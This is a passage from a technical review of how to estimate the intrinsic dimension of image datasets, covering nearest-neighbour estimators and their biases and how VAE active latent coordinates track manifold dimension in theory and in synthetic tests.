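Every estimate is far below the number of pixel values, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues concluded that orders of magnitude fewer variables than pixels can describe these datasets. They then tested whether networks learn lower-dimensional data from fewer examples.

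The rise with k is unexpected, because averaging reciprocals should give the same result for every k if the assumptions hold. Pope and colleagues attribute it to an upward bias at large k. It may have another cause, since the estimates grow almost exactly in proportion to (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.95 at k = 20. Dividing by this factor leaves about 14 for MNIST at every k, 26 to 28 for CIFAR-10 and 45 to 52 for ImageNet. The factor would appear if the software had corrected twice for the same overshoot, once by averaging reciprocals and once by using k − 2 in place of k − 1. The published formula has k − 1, so this explanation is a guess, but it also fits the paper's other results. If it is right, most of the spread between 26 and 43 for ImageNet comes from the double correction and not from how the dataset looks at different scales.

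Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues checked the method on images for which they had an upper limit. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, turns a code of 128 numbers into an image of 128 × 128 pixels. The researchers set most of the code to zero and drew the remaining entries at random. With 10 free entries, the images can have at most 10 dimensions, because a Lipschitz network cannot raise the dimension. For images of basenjis, a breed of dog, the estimates settled around 10 as the number of images grew, though they varied with k, the number of neighbours used. For images of coffee, the estimates stayed below 10 at every k, and Pope and colleagues suggest that the generator does not fully use all 10 entries for that class.

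This is a good test of whether the method works on complicated images at all, and a dimension of 10 is close to the estimates for MNIST. It is less informative about ImageNet, where the estimates are up to four times as high.

### Where the scores stop following the dimension

An appendix to the same paper extends the test to other numbers of free entries, with 10,000 basenji images each time.

| Free latent entries | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 10 | Estimate, k = 20 |
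|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

At k = 20, the estimate for images with at most eight dimensions is 11.8, which must be too high. The sharp edges discussed in the previous section may contribute, since they can make a family of images appear to have more dimensions than factors.

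From k = 8 upwards, the estimate levels off near 32 whether 64 or 128 entries vary. The estimator may be unable to tell such high dimensions apart with 10,000 images. But 64 and 128 are only upper limits on the dimension, so BigGAN's basenji images may instead vary in about 32 ways, with the other entries having little effect. Both explanations partly apply to an entry that changes the image only very slightly. It strictly adds a dimension, but its effect is too small to detect at the distances between neighbouring images.

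Data of known dimension show that the estimator is at least partly responsible. Doimo drew 32,000 points evenly from cubes of various dimensions and applied Gride, an extension of TwoNN that compares the distances to more distant neighbours. For the two-dimensional data, Gride estimated 1.97 dimensions from the first and second neighbours and 1.98 from the 16th and 32nd. For the 50-dimensional data, it estimated only 34 and 30. A plateau near 32 is therefore about what we would expect if the basenji images had around 50 dimensions, although they are surely distributed less evenly than the points in a cube.

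Pope and colleagues also added random noise to CIFAR-10 in a chosen number of directions, which made the true dimension at least that number. With 256 noise dimensions, the estimate was 20 at k = 3 and 28 at k = 5, compared with 13 and 21 for the original images. With 2,560, the estimates were 136 and 197, too low by a factor of at least 13. They attribute the underestimate to a shortage of samples, and say the images' own variation may still outweigh the noise.

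These scores show that the estimates are not capped at 32, which gives some support to the idea that BigGAN's images vary substantially in only a few dozen directions. However, they also cast doubt on the absolute figures. At both values of k, ImageNet scored between CIFAR-10 with 256 noise dimensions and with 512. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has more than twenty times as many images and a different distribution, but a score in the twenties or thirties is compatible with a true dimension of several hundred.

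Other estimators give quite different dimension estimates for the same images. GeoMLE repeats the MLE at several neighbourhood sizes and extrapolates to size zero. The graph method measures distances along chains of neighbouring images and compares their distribution with the distribution of distances on spheres of known dimension.

| Estimator | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
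| Graph distances | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| MLE, k = 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |

Pope and colleagues preferred the MLE because, on the basenji images with 10 free entries, GeoMLE and TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension and the graph method greatly underestimated it. This is a fair reason to prefer the MLE for data of about 10 dimensions, but a weaker one at higher dimensions. GeoMLE, which estimated a dimension of 96 for CIFAR-10, was also the method that gave good estimates for high-dimensional cubes.

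All the estimates in this table are still a small fraction of the number of pixel values, but the estimate for noise was also far below its true dimension. Low estimates alone therefore do not show that images have a low dimension.

### Why high dimensions come out too low

As the dimension d grows, the differences the estimator must measure become tiny. Half of the nearer neighbours lie beyond 87% of $T_k$ when d is 5, beyond 98.3% when it is 40 and beyond 99.1% when it is 80. Telling 40 dimensions from 80 therefore requires detecting a shift of less than one percent in these ratios, and curvature or uneven density can easily cause a larger shift.

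One such departure occurs at the edges of the data. Only 4% of a unit square's area lies within 0.01 of a side, but 64% of a 50-dimensional unit cube's volume lies within 0.01 of a face. A ball around a point near a face extends beyond the data, so the number of neighbours inside it grows more slowly than r to the power d, and the estimate is too low. Doimo attributes the low estimates for his 50-dimensional cubes to this effect.

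Schulte and Rügamer measured the error on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of many different dimensions. Both the MLE and TwoNN underestimated the true dimension by more as it rose, for every number of neighbours tested. When Schulte and Rügamer kept the true dimension at 50 and varied only the ambient dimension, the estimates hardly changed, so the large number of pixels does not in itself cause the error.

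The number of images sets a more basic limit. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle derived it in 1992 for the correlation dimension, an older measure that counts how many pairs of points lie within a distance r of each other and takes the slope of that count on logarithmic axes. A dataset of n points contains about n²/2 pairs, all of them closer together than the data's diameter R. The number of pairs closer than r is then about

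$$\frac{n^2}{2}\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^d.$$

Measuring a slope requires at least one pair of images at a distance well below R. If that distance is a tenth of R, then d can be at most about 2 log₁₀ n, which is 8 for 10,000 images and about 12 for the 1.2 million images of ImageNet.

The published estimates exceed this limit without contradicting it, because the MLE and TwoNN do not need distances that differ by a factor of ten. They compare neighbours at almost equal distances and pool the small differences over many images, so they can return figures well above 12. But the shortage of close pairs still affects them, because the nearest neighbours they use can be far away. Among n points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the typical distance from the centre to the nearest point is about n^(−1/d) times the ball's radius. With 1.2 million points and d = 43, that is 72% of the radius.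 Bringing the nearest neighbour within a tenth of the radius would take 10^43 images.

If ImageNet has 43 dimensions, the nearest neighbours of a typical photograph are almost as far away as any other photograph. There is then little reason to assume, as the method does, that they lie in a small, flat region with constant density. A low estimate, such as 3 for images of one face, can be consistent with this assumption, but an estimate of 43 from a million images undermines it.

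### Curvature, noise and the choice of pixel distance

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators on 18 surfaces of known dimension, with 100 samples of each. On spheres with 500 points, the MLE averaged 4.8 for a true dimension of 5, 8.3 for 10 and 13.5 for 20. TwoNN was somewhat more accurate, averaging 4.9, 9.2 and 15.9. DANCo also uses the angles between neighbours and compares the data with simulated data of each possible dimension. It averaged 20.1 on the 20-dimensional sphere. Uneven sampling increased the errors on most surfaces, even for estimators that had handled high dimensions well.

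The effect of curvature depends on how much the surface bends within a neighbourhood. Shrinking a sphere made it bend more sharply but did not change the estimates, because 100 neighbours out of 1,000 cover the same share of a small sphere as of a large one. On a three-dimensional surface that twists through six dimensions, the MLE averaged 3.4 with 500 points. Local PCA, which counts the directions in which a neighbourhood has substantial variance, averaged 5.8, because the bending produces variance in extra directions. Curvature can therefore raise an estimate while the edges of the data lower it, and nobody knows the balance between the two for photographs.

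Noise makes it harder to choose the size of the neighbourhood. Noise outweighs the structure of the surface in a small neighbourhood, as in Doimo's spiral, but the surface bends too much in a large one. In the tests with noise, all eight estimators were biased upwards on a five-dimensional sphere, and TwoNN and DANCo, which are among the best on clean data, were the most sensitive. Collecting more points didn't help, because more points bring the neighbours closer together, towards the scale at which noise dominates.

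The estimators ranked very differently on real images than on artificial surfaces. For 698 rendered faces with three known factors, TwoNN estimated 3.5 dimensions and the MLE 4.3. CA-PCA, a form of local PCA that corrects for curvature, had been among the best on the artificial surfaces but estimated 25.7. For 6,742 handwritten 1s from MNIST, the estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7, with CA-PCA the highest and TwoNN at about 13. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux think that many small variances add up in data with hundreds of pixels and distort the estimates from PCA-based methods. They still recommend CA-PCA and TwoNN as the default pair, with DANCo as a third estimator when the two disagree.

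Researchers commonly expect images of the digit 1 to have 8 to 11 dimensions, and most of the other estimates are in or near that range. But Doimo notes that the true value is unknown and the range is only a consensus about what is plausible. A new estimate within it is therefore weak confirmation, particularly when it comes from the same kind of method as earlier estimates. His own analysis gave between 8 and 13 dimensions, with higher values for smaller neighbourhoods, so the estimate depends on the scale even for this simple set.

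All of these methods measure the distance between two images by adding up squared differences between pixels. This choice does not affect the dimension as strictly defined, but it can affect estimates from a finite sample. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the dimension stays the same under any reversible transformation that neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. Multiplying the contrast in the lower half of every photograph by ten, for example, would leave the dimension unchanged, but which photographs are neighbours would then depend almost entirely on their lower halves.

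Ordinary pixel distance has a similar bias. If a person in a striped shirt moves sideways by the width of one stripe, dark stripes replace light ones and the pixels change a great deal, though the scene hardly changes. Two unrelated photographs with a bright sky above dark ground may be fairly close. In a collection of a million different scenes, a photograph's nearest neighbours are therefore likely to share its broad layout of light and dark rather than its content. The estimates probably describe mostly how those layouts vary, and miss many of the ways fine detail can change.

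### Estimates that rise where the dimension cannot

Researchers who use these estimators often concede that the figures are too low and treat them as lower limits. They argue that comparisons are still meaningful because the error should be similar in each case. Schulte and Rügamer tested this argument on the layers of trained networks, where the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next because the layers are Lipschitz.

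In several well-known image-recognition networks, TwoNN estimates rose in the early layers and fell in later ones, as earlier studies had also observed. Each measurement used 500 images from one of the seven largest ImageNet categories. The rise appeared within each category, so mixing manifolds of different dimensions does not explain it. It also appeared in language models and in vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

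Schulte and Rügamer traced the pattern to the distances between neighbours. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios move towards one and the estimate rises. In the earlier example, adding 1 to each of the distances 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 raises the estimate from 7.9 to 16.5. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates rise and fall with an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over straight-line directions. Two datasets with the same dimension could therefore get different estimates if one spreads its variance more evenly.

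The result concerns layers, not collections of photographs, so it doesn't prove that the ImageNet figure is wrong. But it creates a problem for anyone who treats the estimates as lower limits. If the highest estimate in any layer is a true lower limit, the images that entered the network must have at least that many dimensions, and the estimate from their pixels is too low by at least the difference. If the highest estimate is not a true lower limit, the estimators can also overestimate the dimension of image data, and nobody can rely on them as lower limits.

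### What a finite sample can certify

Some of these problems are specific to particular estimators, and estimating the dimension is easy in ideal conditions. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite a result by Kim and colleagues (2019) that applies when data lie exactly on a well-behaved manifold with limited curvature. The best possible method's probability of getting the dimension wrong then falls exponentially with the number of samples, even in the hardest case. However, that rate depends on constants that nobody knows for photographs, and the result does not cover noisy data.

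When data are noisy, adding more samples can make a dimension estimate worse. Choi studied an estimator that counts the directions of substantial variance in smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. If the noise stays at a fixed level while the number of samples grows, the estimate eventually equals the full ambient dimension. Choi proves that the estimator finds the true dimension if each point is measured repeatedly and the measurements are averaged, so that the remaining noise shrinks faster than the neighbourhoods. Photograph collections usually contain only one exposure of each scene, so this averaging is usually impossible. The proof also assumes that the surface is regular at every scale.

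A finite sample cannot establish that the support of a distribution is exactly a manifold. Choi shows this by comparing a circle of radius one with the same circle plus a short straight spur, which is not a manifold at the point where the spur begins. If the spur is 0.001 long, a random sample of 1,000 points has an 85% chance of missing it, and for any sample size, some spur is short enough that the sample will probably miss it. A test that rarely accepts a circle with a spur as a manifold, however short the spur, must therefore also rarely accept a perfect circle.

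Data can lie close to a surface and still have a different dimension from it. For example, a ring of width 0.002 is two-dimensional, but all of it lies within 0.001 of a one-dimensional circle.

What one can certify is closeness. While the test by Fefferman and colleagues asks only whether some suitable manifold exists, Choi's procedure starts from a particular surface, fitted to one part of the data, and checks it against another part. Suppose that none of n new points lies further than t from the surface. Leaving measurement noise aside, one can then say with confidence 1 − δ that the share of all data lying further away than t is at most

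$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 new images and 95% confidence, this is 1.4%. The guarantee holds for any data distribution and does not depend on the ambient dimension, so it avoids most of the difficulties of the neighbour methods. But someone has to supply the surface. Choi's verifier handles simple shapes such as circles, arcs and tori, and nobody can write down a similar formula for photographs. An autoencoder's decoder defines an explicit surface whose dimension is at most the length of the code, and a new image's distance from that surface is at most its reconstruction error. But unless we also check how tightly the surface folds, being close to it could be as uninformative as being close to a very long curve.

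### Whether the order of datasets survives

The most plausible defence of the neighbour estimates is that they rank datasets correctly even if every figure is wrong. Several results from Pope and colleagues support this. Their estimate for CIFAR-10 rose each time they increased the number of noise dimensions. They also took a dataset of letters in different fonts and added up to four kinds of change: scaling, shifting, rotation and shearing. At k = 5, the estimate rose with each addition, from 3.2 to 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and finally 9.4. When they shrank four datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and used pairs of categories from each, MNIST still had the lowest estimate, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

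The letters also show that the estimates are reliable only for ranking datasets. Each change adds one factor, but the first raised the estimate by 2.7 and the last by 0.6. So if the estimate for ImageNet is twice that for CIFAR-10, ImageNet doesn't necessarily have twice as many dimensions.

Even the order of the estimates is unreliable in some cases. It can change with k, although Pope and colleagues state that it does not. CelebA scores below CIFAR-100 at k = 3 and k = 5 but above it at k = 10 and k = 20. The order also depends on the estimator. Of the four datasets in the comparison above, TwoNN gives MNIST the highest dimension and the MLE gives it the lowest. The basenji images with 128 free entries scored no higher than those with 64. In neural networks, the estimates are higher for a layer than for the layer it was computed from, which is the wrong order.

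A ranking of datasets by dimension is most credible when the datasets have similar resolution, noise and numbers of images, and when the estimates are low enough for the estimator to respond to a change in dimension. The 32 × 32 comparison uses the same resolution for every dataset, but it also shows how much the preparation of the images affects the estimates. The estimates for the ImageNet pairs were between about 15 and 22, well below the 26 to 43 for the full dataset. The change in resolution and the smaller number of images may both have contributed to this difference.

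Nicholas Konz and Maciej Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, studied eleven datasets of natural photographs and medical scans. For both kinds of image, networks made more errors on datasets with a higher estimated dimension, but errors rose more steeply for scans. They attribute part of this difference to how abruptly the correct label changes between similar images, which depends on the task rather than on the images' dimension. Estimates can therefore be useful for comparing datasets of one kind of image, but the same estimate has different consequences for photographs and scans.

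The evidence that large photographs have a higher intrinsic dimension than small ones is weaker than the seven-dataset table suggests. Pope and colleagues report results from the three alternative estimators only for MNIST, SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, so the MLE is the only evidence for ranking MS-COCO and ImageNet highest.

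## How a VAE can find the dimension of its data: theory and synthetic tests

Estimates from neighbouring images become unreliable when every neighbour is far away. The number of latent coordinates that a trained VAE uses to store information provides a different estimate. The designer sets only the upper limit on this number, the latent dimension κ. If a VAE used exactly d coordinates for data of intrinsic dimension d, however large κ was, counting them would measure the data's dimension. Researchers have proved that this happens under certain conditions and have tested it on artificial data of known dimension.

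### What a latent coordinate costs

Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ be the mean and variance that the encoder gives latent coordinate j for an image x. With z for the noisy code drawn from them and g for the decoder, twice the loss L that the VAE minimises is the average over all images of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_z\|x-g(z)\|^2 + D\log(2\pi\gamma) + \sum_{j=1}^{\kappa}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right).$$

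The first term is the squared pixel error divided by the decoder variance γ. The second term falls as γ falls, so a VAE that learns γ can lower its loss by making γ small, as long as its pixel errors are also small. The sum over code coordinates penalizes codes that differ from a standard Gaussian, and a coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to it. The loss is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

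Suppose that raising coordinate j by a small amount δ moves the decoded image by a distance aδ. Encoder noise of variance σ² in that coordinate then adds a²σ² to the expected squared error. The parts of the expression that depend on σ² are

$$\frac{a^2\sigma^2}{\gamma}+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\gamma}{a^2+\gamma}.$$

*Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data* (Koehler, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula for linear decoders. The formula holds approximately for nonlinear decoders when the noise is small.

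If the coordinate has no effect on the image, a is zero and the best encoder variance is 1, the variance of the standard Gaussian. If it does have an effect, the best variance shrinks toward 0 along with γ. For example, with a = 1 and γ = 0.0001, it is about 0.0001.

With the best variance in place, a coordinate adds log(1 + a²/γ) to twice the loss, plus its squared mean. For an unused coordinate this is zero. For an active one it is log(1/γ) plus a number that hardly depends on γ. If r coordinates are active and the decoder can rebuild each image perfectly from the means, then

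$$2L\approx(D-r)\log\gamma+\text{constant}.$$

An unnecessary active dimension raises L by about ½ log(1/γ), which is 4.6 nats at γ = 0.0001. Reducing a doesn't avoid this increase, because the codes must then be further apart to produce the same images, which makes their squared means larger.

Leaving out a coordinate needed to reconstruct the images raises L much more than adding an extra one. If its absence causes a squared error of 0.01, L rises by 0.01/(2γ), or 50 nats at γ = 0.0001. This increase grows like 1/γ, while the increase from an extra coordinate grows only like the logarithm of 1/γ. At a small enough γ, the solution with the lowest L uses just enough coordinates for perfect reconstruction.

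For data exactly on a manifold, γ can keep falling toward zero. Koehler and colleagues show that the best γ equals the average squared error per pixel value. Each active coordinate adds an error of about γ, so r of them produce an average error of rγ/D per value. For the five-dimensional cup photographs, this is about 30,000 times smaller than γ. Lowering γ to match also lowers the best encoder variances, which reduces the error again. *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (Dai and Wipf, 2019) proves more generally that, for any γ, some smaller value gives a lower loss. With real photographs, sensor noise and the limits of the network leave some error, and γ stops falling when it reaches that level.

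### Active dimensions without a manifold

The calculation is exact for a linear decoder, which multiplies the code by a matrix and adds a fixed image. *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed that with this decoder, the VAE loss reduces to that of probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), which models data as a Gaussian spread along a few directions, plus equal noise of variance γ in every direction.

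Suppose the data have variance v along one of their principal directions. Without a latent coordinate for that direction, the model has to treat all of this variation as noise, which adds v/γ + log γ to twice the loss. With a coordinate, the model can match the variance exactly, and the direction adds 1 + log v. The coordinate therefore saves

$$\frac{v}{\gamma}-1-\log\frac{v}{\gamma},$$

which is zero at v = γ and grows as v rises above γ. If v is below γ, the assumed noise already exceeds the variation in the data, and a coordinate cannot help. So the optimal VAE keeps a direction only if its variance exceeds γ, and the encoder variance for that direction is γ/v.

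Suppose Gaussian data have 150,528 values per image and a variance of 1/i² along the i-th principal direction. Every direction has some variance, so the data's support is the whole 150,528-dimensional space. With enough latent coordinates, an optimal linear VAE would still keep only a small number of directions at any fixed γ.

| γ | Directions kept | Share of total variance | Encoder variance below 0.05 |
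|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 10 | 94% | 2 |
| 0.0001 | about 100 | 99.4% | 22 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000 | 99.9% | 223 |

At γ = 0.01, the VAE would use about 10 coordinates whether κ was 50 or 500, and would still reproduce most of the variation, so one could easily and wrongly conclude that the data lie on a ten-dimensional manifold. Dai and Wipf note that γ is usually fixed at about 1, and the number of coordinates used then depends on that choice. A claim about dimension has to state a length scale, and here γ serves as that scale.

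The encoder variances in this example would show no gap between used and unused coordinates. At γ = 0.01, they are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on up to 0.81. The count therefore also depends on the chosen cutoff, as the last column shows.

A learned γ would help too. In this model, γ settles at the average variance of the directions left out, which is about 0.00000013 for κ = 50. The 50th direction has a variance of 0.0004, far above γ, so all 50 coordinates would be active. With κ = 1,000, all 1,000 would be. For data on a flat surface of dimension d, the number of active coordinates would stop growing at d. If this number levels off as κ grows, that is therefore some evidence of a low dimension, but only if γ is low enough to reveal any remaining directions.

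### Pruning in deeper networks

Dai and colleagues attributed a VAE's unused coordinates to the encoder variances, which VAEs usually set separately for each coordinate. The penalty on squared means cannot explain them, since squared penalties favour many small values over a few large ones. Suppose two coordinates move the image in the same direction, each with half the squared effect of a single coordinate. At γ = 0.0001 and a = 1, the two together add 8.5 nats to the loss, while the single coordinate adds 4.6. In the linear case, the best solutions therefore use no more coordinates than the number of directions they keep. An ordinary autoencoder adds no noise to its codes, so using extra coordinates does not raise its loss in this way.

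To see whether deeper networks do the same, Dai and colleagues passed random 20-dimensional Gaussian codes through a fixed network with two hidden layers to produce data points with 400 values each. They trained VAEs with 30 latent coordinates on these data, varying the number of hidden layers in the encoder and the decoder from zero to three. They counted a coordinate as unused if its weights in the decoder's first layer were less than 5% as large as those of the strongest coordinate.

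With no hidden layer in the decoder, all 30 coordinates stayed in use, because a curved 20-dimensional surface extends in more than 20 straight directions. With one hidden layer, the average number in use over ten runs fell to between 20.4 and 21.1. With three, it was 20.0 for every encoder. The researchers found no ordinary autoencoder that could do this. The test shows that a VAE can recover the right dimension from an excessive κ, but that a decoder that is too simple makes the estimate too high.

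Corrupted data can have the opposite effect and make a VAE find too few dimensions. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced up to half of the entries in 100-dimensional data with random values and let the decoder assign each entry its own noise variance. The encoder variances clustered near 0 and 1. For a two-dimensional surface, about 4% of them were near 0, as expected with two useful coordinates out of 50. For a ten-dimensional surface with κ = 10, all the variances stayed near 0 until more than 30% of the entries were corrupt. Some then moved to 1, which left the VAE using fewer than ten dimensions. Nearest-neighbour methods, by contrast, give higher estimates when the data are noisy.

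A VAE can also find the wrong dimension if its decoder is too flexible. Dai and colleagues prove that a VAE with a single latent coordinate can drive its loss down without limit on any finite training set. The decoder divides the line of possible codes into segments and maps each segment to one training image, so the VAE has one active dimension whatever the dimension of the data. Dai and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the decoder's complexity would have to grow with the number of training images.

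### From an argument to a theorem

Dai and Wipf extended the analysis to curved manifolds. They proved that as γ approaches zero, an optimal VAE reconstructs every point on the manifold perfectly, despite the encoder noise. They argued only informally, by the same reasoning as above, that it does so with the fewest possible active dimensions.

Dai and Wipf also pointed out that learning the manifold is a separate task from learning how the data are distributed along it. Because the loss contains (D − r) log γ, a tiny improvement in fit can outweigh a mistake in the distribution. For a 32 × 32 colour image with 30 active dimensions, halving γ lowers the loss by more than 1,000 nats. A VAE may therefore find the right manifold and still generate points in the wrong proportions along it, so they train a second VAE on the codes of the first.

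Zheng, He and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing proof in *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*. They call a latent coordinate active if its encoder variance approaches zero as γ does. They showed that, in this limit, an optimal VAE almost surely has exactly d active coordinates, and its reconstruction error shrinks in proportion to γ.

The proof compares the loss when fewer than d, exactly d, or more than d coordinates are active, meaning that their variance shrinks as fast as γ. With fewer than d, some reconstruction error remains, and its contribution to the loss grows like 1/γ. With exactly d, upper and lower bounds on the loss both scale as (D − d) log γ. Each further active coordinate adds log(1/γ) to the loss without improving the reconstruction. The theorem is stated with (D − d) log γ as the rate for L, while the proof derives it for 2L, but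 the factor of two does not affect the number of active coordinates.

The conditions are strict. The data must lie exactly on one manifold of dimension d, with d below D and κ at least d. The networks may be arbitrarily complex, but the functions that give the mean code and the mean image must be Lipschitz. Training must also reach the global optimum, the lowest loss any setting of the network could achieve.

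The manifold must also be smoothly equivalent to flat d-dimensional space. This rules out closed shapes such as a sphere, the loop traced by turntable photographs, or the Klein bottle that high-contrast image patches cluster around. It also rules out data that lie on several disconnected manifolds. Dai and Wipf make the same assumption and acknowledge that some real data have other shapes.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list the work of Zheng and colleagues among the studies whose low estimates for images support the manifold hypothesis. The theorem cannot provide that support by itself, because it assumes that a manifold exists. Under that assumption, if the data have dimension d and training succeeds, the VAE will have d active dimensions. But the linear example shows that data can also produce d active dimensions without lying on a d-dimensional manifold.

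### Tests with known dimensions

Zheng and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with a true dimension of 2 to 10. They drew points from a mixture of five Gaussians, multiplied them by a random matrix and applied the sigmoid function to each value. Each training set had 100,000 points, with 10, 20 or 30 values per point. The VAEs had 20 latent coordinates and learned γ. A coordinate counted as active if its encoder variance was below 0.05.

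| Values per data point | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 6 | d = 8 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The count was right in 13 of the 15 cases. Both errors occurred when the data had nearly or exactly as many dimensions as values, and the theorem doesn't cover the case where the two are equal. The encoder variances also clearly separated the active coordinates from the inactive ones. For one six-dimensional dataset, the six active coordinates had variances between about 0.002 and 0.014, and the other 14 had variances of 1.0000. When Zheng and colleagues allowed only five latent coordinates for data with 6, 8 or 10 dimensions, all five were active, so a count equal to κ may mean that κ is too small.

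These data are easier than images because undoing the sigmoid on each value separately flattens the curved surface. The surface therefore has no folds or closed loops and meets the theorem's requirements exactly.

Even here, the result depended on the starting value of γ, which was the only thing Zheng and colleagues varied in a test on ten-dimensional data with 20 values per point.

| Natural logarithm of starting γ | Active dimensions (true value 10) | Final loss |
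|---|---|---|
| −20 | 10 | −28.39 |
| −10 | 9 | −28.57 |
| 0 | 8 | −27.56 |
| 10 | 3 | −13.89 |
| 20 | 1 | −1.70 |

A large starting γ puts only a small penalty on pixel errors, so the VAE can switch off useful coordinates early in training and never recover them. The last two runs clearly failed, with far higher losses than the others. But the run with nine active dimensions reached a slightly lower loss than the run with the correct ten, so someone who didn't know the true dimension and chose the run with the lowest loss would have picked the wrong number.

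### Conditional VAEs and several manifolds

A conditional VAE gives both the encoder and the decoder extra information about each data point, such as a label. The penalty on codes does not apply to this information. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the information determines t of the data's d dimensions, an optimal conditional VAE has d − t active dimensions. For instance, if a VAE for the cup photographs were given the lamp's two coordinates, it would need only three active dimensions, for the cup.

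In a test on ten-dimensional data, VAEs that were given 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 of the underlying coordinates had 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 active dimensions respectively, as predicted. Data that fill the whole space can therefore become low-dimensional once part of their variation is known, so the dimension of an image collection depends on what information about each image the model is given.

Labels can also tell the model which of several manifolds a data point comes from. Zheng and colleagues combined data from five manifolds, with dimensions 1 to 5, and gave the VAE each point's label. With an ordinary decoder, the count was 4 for every manifold. When they added a layer that let the decoder switch latent coordinates on and off according to the label, each count matched the manifold's dimension. They leave a formal proof for this case to future work.

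In this test, the count of 4 active dimensions was neither the average dimension of the manifolds nor the largest. If natural images lie on a union of manifolds, the number of active dimensions in an ordinary VAE may therefore not match the dimension of any of them. The improved decoder avoided this problem, but it required a label for each point showing which manifold it belonged to, and nobody has such labels for photographs.

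### When training finds too many dimensions

Koehler and colleagues studied the solutions that gradient training finds, rather than the optimal VAE. They began with linear VAEs and data on a flat subspace. In this setting, the loss can fall towards minus infinity even if the decoder generates data with more dimensions than the subspace has, so such a fall does not guarantee the right dimension.

They then proved that gradient training avoids these solutions in the linear case. The part of the decoder's output outside the data's subspace shrinks at least exponentially during training, as long as the decoder's weights and γ stay bounded. The proof treats training as a continuous process and assumes the encoder variances are always optimal.

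In their experiments, linear VAEs with 20 latent coordinates learned subspaces of 3 to 12 dimensions, and the decoder's output always had the correct dimension. But in three of the seven settings, the average number of active coordinates (those with encoder variance near zero) was slightly too high, such as 3.7 instead of 3. Some coordinates must have duplicated each other, so the number of active coordinates can exceed the dimension of the decoder's output. The VAEs also learned the wrong distribution within the subspace, as Dai and Wipf had predicted. In one example, the data's largest variance was 16.4 and the VAE's was 7.85.

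For curved data, Koehler and colleagues used two families of artificial datasets. One consisted of points on spheres, padded with zeros to give each point more coordinates. In the other, each point had d independent Gaussian coordinates, one more equal to a sigmoid of their weighted sum, and zero padding. They counted the encoder variances below 0.1. In a second round, they kept γ at or above about 0.018.

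| Data | d | D | κ | Count, γ free | Count, γ at least 0.018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Sphere | 2 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sphere | 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Sphere | 4 | 21 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Sphere | 6 | 14 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 17 | 8 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | 22 | 16 | 6.3 | 5 |
| Sigmoid | 7 | 15 | 13 | 7.3 | 7 |
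| Sigmoid | 7 | 28 | 24 | 8 | 7 |

With γ free, the count was correct in one case and too high in all the others. It stayed well below κ in most cases, so training still favoured relatively few dimensions. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, so they did not reveal the error. When Koehler and colleagues generated new points from the VAE trained on a two-dimensional sphere in 16 dimensions, more than half fell inside the sphere. The VAE had learned to fill the three-dimensional ball, which has one more dimension than the data.

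The lower limit on γ corrected the count for the sigmoid data but not for the spheres. The linear rule suggests a reason. The sigmoid bends only gently, and with typical weights, the best straight-line fit leaves a variance of roughly 0.004 to 0.012. That is below 0.018, so describing the bend may not have been worth another coordinate. If so, the VAE had the right number of dimensions partly because it did not model the curvature. This would fit the finding that the generated points lay no closer to the true surface on average than before. It does not explain everything, since Koehler and colleagues report similar outcomes with some lower limits on γ smaller than these variances.

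For the spheres, the limited runs gave exactly d + 1 active dimensions every time, which is the number of coordinates a continuous code needs to give every point of a sphere a different value. A network could come close with d coordinates, but its code would have to change extremely steeply around one point. So the number of active dimensions may measure how many coordinates a smooth code needs, which for a closed surface is more than the intrinsic dimension.

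### How the theorem and the failures fit together

The results on spheres do not contradict the theorem of Zheng and colleagues, because a sphere isn't equivalent to flat space. The sigmoid surfaces are equivalent to flat space, and the networks that Koehler and colleagues used could represent them perfectly. The optimal VAE for them has d active dimensions, but gradient training failed to find it.

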